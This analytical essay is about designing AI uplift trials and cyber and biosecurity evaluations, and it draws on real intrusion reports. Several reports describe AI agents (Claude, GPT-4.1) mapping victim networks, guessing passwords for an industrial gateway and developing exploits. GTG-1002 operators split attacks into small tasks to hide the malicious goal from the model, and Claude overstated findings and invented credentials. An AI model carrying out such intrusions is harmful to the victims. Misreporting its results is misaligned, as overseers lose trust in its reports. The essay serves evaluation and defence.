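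The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, YouTube, public databases, online textbooks and preprints. They could read discussion forums but not post in them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, on both the devices and the network. The 77 people in the other group could use the same sites and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the researchers assigned people to groups, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

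| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who met the attendance rules | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row is the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance. It shows no benefit from models but doesn't rule one out. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

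The cell culture results are more favourable to the models. The difference just missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). The second comparison is less reliable because the groups may no longer have been random after some people dropped out. People with models also got further on average. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although this analysis was exploratory. The researchers estimate that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

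The models' effect was probably small partly because the control group could use YouTube, which both groups rated as the most helpful resource, above any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, which is hard to convey in text. If the control group had been limited to written sources, the models might have looked more useful.

Neither group received a protocol. The researchers described each task only by its goal and gave no training on the equipment. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. For the cloning task, both groups got the DNA sequences of the pieces and of the finished product, but they had to find out how to join the pieces. The models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for this task, and people with models requested the right materials no more often than the control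 group did.

These conditions fit an attacker who has a laboratory and the public web but no expert or tested protocol. They fit less well for an attacker with an adviser, because the researchers blocked email and messaging and banned study outside the sessions. The uplift from the model would be smaller for someone who has a friend with laboratory experience, if that friend could answer the same questions.

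Four people in the control group reported using AI tools anyway, in at most a quarter of their sessions. This reduces the measured uplift, because it gives the control group some of the help under test. Excluding these four people did not change any of the conclusions. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The trial that handed out the paper

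In all of these trials, people had to find their own sources. None of the published descriptions mentions a control group that was given well-chosen papers or a tested protocol, though an attacker may have such material, for instance from a former colleague. Among the recent trials, one task in a large study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio comes closest to this situation.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based tasks from eight sets of biology questions and problems. The control condition allowed ordinary web search. The other condition added several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a research tool that searches the web by itself. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions.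 The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one condition.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate overall as the control group, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% with models, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

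The exception was Long-Form Virology, a design task of up to 13 hours in several parts, for which the researchers gave everyone the key published paper and two hours to study it. The control group scored 0.582 and the people with models scored 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper changed the task from finding literature to reading it. If models would mainly have helped people find the paper, the control group no longer needed that help.

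This is plausible, but so are other explanations. About 15 people did the task, so each group probably had seven or eight members, and differences between individuals could have hidden even a sizeable effect. The task also differs from the others in length, subject and marking. The researchers accidentally left one required item out of the instructions for its last part, and then marked people on seven criteria instead of ten. Models didn't clearly help people who had the paper, but every group had it, so the trial doesn't show whether models would have helped people without it.

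### The model, the file and both together

A trial needs four groups to separate the effect of a model from the effect of a document. Suppose people try to break into a test server, and some of them get a target file, such as a report on the server's software. The success rates here are invented.

| | No target file | Target file |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 25% |
| Model | 20% | 60% |

The model adds 10 percentage points for people without the file (20 − 10) and 35 for people with it (60 − 25), an average of 22.5. The file adds 15 points for people without the model (25 − 10) and 40 for people with it (60 − 20), an average of 27.5.

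The *interaction* is how much the effect of the model changes when people also have the file:

*(60 − 25) − (20 − 10) = 25 points.*

The effect of the file is 60 − 20 = 40 with the model and 25 − 10 = 15 without it, so the difference is again 25. Here the model and the file together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. This could happen if the report is too technical for most people to follow and the model explains it.

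A trial with only two of the four groups can give very different answers:

| Groups compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Model and file, against neither | +50 points |
| Model without file, against no model without file | +10 points |
| Model with file, against no model with file | +35 points |
| Model without file, against file without model | −5 points |

A tester who gives a file to the model's users but not to the control group will find a 50-point difference and may attribute all of it to the model. The model alone accounts for 10 of those points, the file alone for 15, and the interaction between them for 25. Giving the file only to the control group makes the model look slightly harmful, because the file alone adds 5 points more than the model alone.

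The two fair comparisons also disagree, and both are right. The 10 points apply to attackers without the file and the 35 points to attackers with it. If *q* is again the share of attackers who have the file, the average uplift is

*q × 35 + (1 − q) × 10.*

The average uplift is 12.5 points if one attacker in ten has the file and 32.5 points if nine in ten do. A trial that gives the file to neither group treats them equally, but it understates the uplift for most attackers in the second case.

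The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the success rates are 10% with neither, 40% with only the model, 45% with only the file and 50% with both. The model then adds 30 points without the file but only 5 with it, because the file already contains most of what the model would have told people. Zhang and colleagues explain the Long-Form Virology result this way, with the key paper as the file. Their trial tested only the conditions with the file, the right-hand column of the table, so it can't show whether the model would have helped people who didn't have the paper.

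In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, both humans and GPT-4 argued with and without personal data. GPT-4 argued by itself, so the study was a human baseline comparison rather than an uplift trial.

Cost is one likely reason that uplift trials stop at two groups. With the same number of people, the margin of error for the interaction is twice as wide as for the average effect of the model. It therefore takes about four times as many people to measure both equally well. With the invented success rates in the first table and 38 people in each cell, for a total close to that of Hong and colleagues' trial, the interaction would be

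*25 ± 26 points.*

Even one of the largest trials so far would be slightly too small to confirm such a big effect. For short tasks, testers could have each person work in all four conditions on different questions, much as ten of Zhang and colleagues' participants alternated between two. Differences between people would then not affect the comparison. This wouldn't work for eight weeks of laboratory training, because someone who learns a technique with a model's help can't unlearn it for the next condition.

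### Experts with the web against models without it

Human baselines usually compare a model with experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The table compares these experts with the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

| Group | Sources | Time per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, control condition | Web search | Up to 90 minutes | 5.1% |
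| Experts | Anything except models and colleagues | 15 to 30 minutes | 22.2% |
| Novices with models | Web search and several models | Up to 90 minutes | 27.7% |

The 5.1% result shows that the web alone did little to help people without training, even though they had more time than the experts. Open search didn't make the questions easy, which supports using a control group with internet access.

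The novices with models scored higher than the experts, but they had three to six times as long for each question. A fair test of whether a model can substitute for expertise would give both groups the same time. The lead is also small for a trial with 60 questions. Treating each question as a single attempt gives a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 40% for the novices' score.

Models working alone had less information than the experts. For the Virology Capabilities Test and similar question sets, Zhang and colleagues gave the model each question in a single prompt, without worked examples, and they describe no search tool. In earlier work they cite, the leading model still beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. If those experts could search and the model couldn't, the result is more convincing, because a browser would probably have raised the model's score.

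More recent models have a much larger lead. *Section 2* of the summary mentioned above reports a score of 0.574 for Claude Mythos Preview, against an expert baseline of 0.221. A difference in reference material is unlikely to explain that gap unless the model could search far more effectively than the experts.

On Long-Form Virology, people had the key paper, while the models working alone had to find suitable literature using web access and tools, which they consistently did. People with models scored higher than the average model alone. But two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. In the last part, the models were also scored on all ten criteria, while people were scored on only seven. The result can't show that people improved on the models' work, because at least these three differences in conditions could also have affected the scores.

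People can find the answer key online, as search agents do. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. A human baseline with open search therefore needs the same checks for solution contamination as a model with a browser. Leaked answers would make the model look weaker against a human baseline, or less useful in an uplift trial if the control group found them.

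### Who counts as a comparable expert?

In cyber tests, the largest difference in information can be what the expert already knows about the code. Someone who has maintained a program for years knows where each part is and which parts tend to break, while an equally skilled outside contractor has to read the code first. Suppose the maintainer can repair a fault in one hour, and the contractor needs six, five of them for reading. An agent that repairs the fault has matched one hour of human work if the maintainer is the baseline, or six hours if the contractor is.

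Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The contractor starts without knowing the code, as an outside attacker would, while the maintainer resembles a disgruntled employee and shows how quickly the work goes for somebody with the background. If the agent gets the maintainer's notes and the contractor doesn't, the comparison will exaggerate the agent's skill. A tester could give the notes to both or to neither, and report which.

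A short time limit penalises people who have to learn the background during the test more than people who already know it. In the example, an hour is plenty for the maintainer but far too little for the contractor. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* includes an outside assessment by the research organisation METR, which compared an agent built on GPT-4o with people given different amounts of time on 86 tasks in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity.

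Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should describe the resources people had during a baseline test and any differences from the model's test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers guidance for randomized trials. It cites CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, which adapt medical standards for reporting and planning trials to studies of AI. Hong and colleagues followed the current version of CONSORT, the main medical standard, and listed the kinds of website each group could use and the ones the researchers blocked. Another team could use that list to rebuild the control group, or give both groups a folder of protocols as well and measure what changes.

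## What attackers have been seen to give models

Investigators' reports on real intrusions are the closest thing to direct evidence of *q*, the share of attackers who have a given document, which no test of a model can measure. Some investigators had the attacker's own files, and others had the AI company's records of how the attacker used the model, so they could see some of what the attacker supplied and some of what the model found for itself.

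### The water utility in Monterrey

In late February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered a large collection of files from an attack on Mexican government organisations that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. An unknown attacker had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to help investigate this part of the attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the files, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

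The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information across it. While cataloguing the machines, Claude found a server with an industrial gateway, software that passes data between the office network and the systems that monitor and control equipment. The attacker had not set out to reach those systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude still identified the gateway, judged it a valuable target because of what it might connect to, and noticed that a single password protected its login page.

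Claude then researched the vendor's documentation and drew up lists of possible passwords that combined the product's defaults with credentials specific to the utility. It tried large numbers of them automatically, and all failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the control network.

In a test, this would count as a cold start from inside the network, as in AISI's "The Last Ones". The attacker gave Claude access and a general instruction, but no industrial context. Claude had presumably read about such gateways in training, and it could look up the vendor's manual, but the manual can't contain credentials specific to the utility.

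A tester who scored only whether the agent reached the control network would record a complete failure. But the agent had recognised an unfamiliar system and seen why it mattered, which was probably the part this attacker was least able to do. Scoring recognition, research and access separately would show this.

According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report by another security company, the attacker also tried several ways of moving further into the utility's network. These failed largely because the utility had patched its machines and managed its passwords well, so a lack of information may not have been what stopped the attacker at the end. The attacker did steal several thousand procurement and bidding records.

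### 305 servers' worth of stolen data

Elsewhere in the campaign, at the federal tax authority, the attacker used a custom program to collect data from breached servers, including their running processes, configurations and credentials, and send it to GPT-4.1 for analysis. SOCRadar reports that the program covered 305 internal servers and produced 2,597 structured reports. The attacker then used GPT-4.1's output to give Claude new tasks, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026).

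This is target documentation in the strictest sense, and no search engine could have supplied it. The models also didn't have to realise that the configuration files might be useful, because the attacker's program had already collected the files and given them to the models. Agents have handled that decision badly in tests. In *AgentCyberRange*, agents broke into a company wiki but did not search it systematically.

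The attacker also supplied general material. The attacker began preparing in November 2025 and, by the first intrusion, had a set of prewritten prompts and a list of approved command types. The attacker later added a large cheatsheet of network-testing techniques. A capable model probably knew most of these already, so the cheatsheet may have added little knowledge. Claude and the attacker also developed exploits for 20 catalogued flaws, which resembles the one-day setting because such flaws are publicly described.

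The attacker also asked the model to explain unfamiliar systems and received technical guidance. Over 34 sessions, 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands, or nearly five commands per prompt. The attacker therefore did not have to specify each command, but the ratio doesn't show how much of the thinking the model did, since a prompt can be anything from a detailed plan to the word "continue".

Accounts of the campaign differ on some basic facts. Gambit counts nine organisations including the utility, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 plus the utility. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, while Check Point attributes it to a single, financially motivated operator. Dragos does not identify the attacker and found no overlap with any group it tracks.

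### What GTG-1002's operators left to Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known earlier case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. It counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and found that the group had breached a handful of them.

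The human operators chose the targets and built the framework that connected Claude to a browser, scanners and other tools, most of them standard and open source. After that, they mainly reviewed findings and gave approval at a few points, such as before Claude exploited a flaw, used stolen passwords to get further into a target's systems, or took data out.

Claude did most of the reconnaissance, so the operators did not have to supply a network map. In one successful breach, it discovered the internal services, mapped the complete network across several address ranges and identified valuable systems such as databases. It also kept files on the services, passwords and data it had found, so that an operator could resume the attack days later or hand it to somebody else.

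Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. These figures measure effort, which may be divided differently from difficulty. The framework took skill to build, and Anthropic's example doesn't include the time spent building it.

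The operators also withheld the broader malicious plan from Claude, using a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks for it to carry out. In most cyber tests, the agent knows the final objective, which helps it decide what to look for. These tests therefore give the agent context that some of GTG-1002's agents lacked.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything. They could quickly expose a false password by trying it, but a false claim about which database holds the secrets could waste hours. A tester who gives the agent an accurate map removes this problem, so the result may overstate what the agent could do with a map it made itself.

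Outsiders have been able to check little of Anthropic's account because the company published no technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the account for that reason. The Mexican campaign is better documented because Gambit recovered the attacker's files.

### Research on people

Some state groups have asked models for the kind of profile that the phishing experiments supplied. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that attackers became more productive at reconnaissance in the last quarter of 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, a North Korean group used Google's Gemini to combine public information into profiles of high-value targets. The group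 usually poses as corporate recruiters to reach people at defence companies, so details of a target's career are directly useful to it.

A Chinese group used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on specific people, including some in Pakistan. Google did not see this research lead to direct targeting, but the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign. The research may have helped the group choose those targets, or the group may have been interested in such people anyway.

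The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes requests for the staff hierarchies of finance, security and human resources departments at large companies, and for the companies' relationships with outside firms. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a particular person's computer, and asked the AI model for photos of the person using it.

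The attackers in these cases supplied little more than a name or an employer and wanted the model to produce the target documentation. In Heiding and colleagues' phishing experiment, an agent with a similar starting point usually produced an accurate and useful profile. A persuasion or phishing test can therefore reasonably give the model a profile built from public sources, as long as some profiles contain the mistakes an automated search would make. Including private messages or medical records would need a separate justification.

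### Firmware, old cases and saved notes

Attackers have supplied or worked from each of the four kinds of information testers might consider. The examples below come from the Google report of May 2026 and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026.

| Kind of information | What attackers used | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| General literature | A library distilled from more than 85,000 vulnerability cases of 2010 to 2016 | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
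| Known weakness | Catalogued flaws, analysed in thousands of repetitive prompts | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| One target | The internal software of network and security devices | Anthropic |
| One target | Stolen development software for a drone's vision system | Anthropic |
| Partial solutions | Earlier proofs of concept, and notes saved from previous sessions | Anthropic |

The library of old cases is general literature, but it is meant to teach the model how to read code rather than to describe a particular flaw. Google expects the library to steer a model towards logic errors it might otherwise give low priority. None of the four vulnerability benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 tested this kind of help. It would be easy to test because anyone can download the library. A tester could run the same agent with and without the library on flaws too recent to be in it.

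A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 had Claude analyse the internal software of network devices and compare suspicious code with a knowledge base of vulnerabilities that its AI agents built up over time. The group, whose operators included two undergraduates, then tested exploits on its own copies of the products. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Some of these may be false alarms, which models often raise when they search code, but Anthropic reports that the group's laboratory tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

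A Russian-speaking espionage operation stole the complete drone software package and spent several days working out the product's architecture, parts and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. The attackers got the package by breaking in first, so *q* can change during a campaign. A tester might have dismissed such a package as something no attacker would have at the start.

Some criminals have also sought the kind of information that BountyBench supplies. An attacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions about specific companies as reconnaissance. Such reports helped agents greatly in BountyBench, where the reported flaws were still present. Published reports usually describe flaws that the company has since fixed, so they would help a real attacker less, unless the fix was incomplete or a similar flaw remained elsewhere.

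Other ShinyHunters operators often gave the model little more than a stolen credential and a general goal. They did not necessarily understand the systems they had entered, and let the model examine each one and decide how to find the valuable data. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links another series of attacks, with activity as late as June 2026, to reports of attackers who used Claude and GPT-4.1 to troubleshoot during their campaigns.

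### What detected cases leave out

These cases are a poor sample of attackers. Check Point Research notes that every operation in its digest was discovered through the attackers' own mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, not the victim's defences. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer and leaves no files exposed would not appear in the digest. Anthropic also chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report. Google's researchers find that attackers, like ordinary users, mostly use models for research and troubleshooting.

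Selection could push estimates of *q* in either direction. Suppose investigators detect a share *d₁* of the attackers who supply a certain kind of document and a share *d₀* of those who don't. Among detected cases, the share with the document is

*q × d₁ ÷ (q × d₁ + (1 − q) × d₀).*

Suppose 20% of attackers supply stolen internal files. If investigators detect 10% of those attackers but only 2% of the others, such files will appear in 56% of the known cases. Detection rates could differ in this way if large uploads of stolen data attract an AI company's attention. If the rates are reversed, the files will appear in only 5% of known cases. This is also plausible, because an intelligence service may keep its most valuable documents off any company's servers.

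An AI company's records also show only part of what an attacker knew. Anthropic can see what people send to Claude, but not what an attacker read beforehand or asked another company's model. A short prompt that names a particular server could come from a lucky guess, a week of research or a conversation with an employee of the target.

Nearly all of these reports come from companies that sell computer security (Gambit, Dragos, SOCRadar and Check Point) or AI models (Anthropic and Google). Alarming reports can bring security companies customers, and AI companies benefit from appearing capable and vigilant. Dragos does report some things that make the threat look smaller, including the failed logins and its judgement that current models provide no new capabilities for attacking industrial systems.

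None of the cases has a comparison group. Dragos states that Claude identified the gateway within hours and that manual work typically takes considerably longer, but nobody gave the same network to a similar attacker without a model. Anthropic's September report uses "uplift" for the extra harm that AI makes possible, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. These are investigators' judgements about single cases, so they can't be compared with percentages from a controlled trial. The reports can still show that attackers have used a certain kind of material, which is often what a tester needs to know when deciding whether to include it.

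### Starting conditions for a test

An agent that can scan a network and search the web soon has more information than it was given. At the utility, Claude started without a description of the gateway but soon had the vendor's documentation. In a test without internet access, it would have had to rely on what it remembered from training. In a simulated company with a fictional gateway, even an agent with web access would find no manual unless the testers had written one and made it searchable.

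"Cold start" covers at least two conditions that testers should report separately. AISI's agents on the "Zero Energy" range had attack tools but no internet, while most attackers have both. If an agent fails without the web, a tester can run it again with access to manuals and public notices before concluding that it lacks the skill. Rerunning the test takes less work than building a new range, though testers would still need to check for published solutions.

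A third condition should cover stolen internal data. A tester could give the agent what an intruder would have after taking over one server, such as its configuration files, logs and any passwords stored on it. The data should be as large and untidy as in a real break-in, and most of it should be irrelevant. Supplying only a page with the right password would do the model's sorting for it, and the program at the Mexican tax authority did not do that. Comparing this condition with web access alone would show how much data from one break-in helps with the next.

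Testers also have to decide what an agent may keep between attempts. GTG-10007 saved target lists, stolen credentials and progress notes, and its agents resumed with all of them. A tester who runs an agent ten times and wipes its memory after each run is measuring ten attempts that start from nothing. If an attacker kept the notes, every attempt after the first would start with what the agent had already learned about that network, including any mistakes in its notes.
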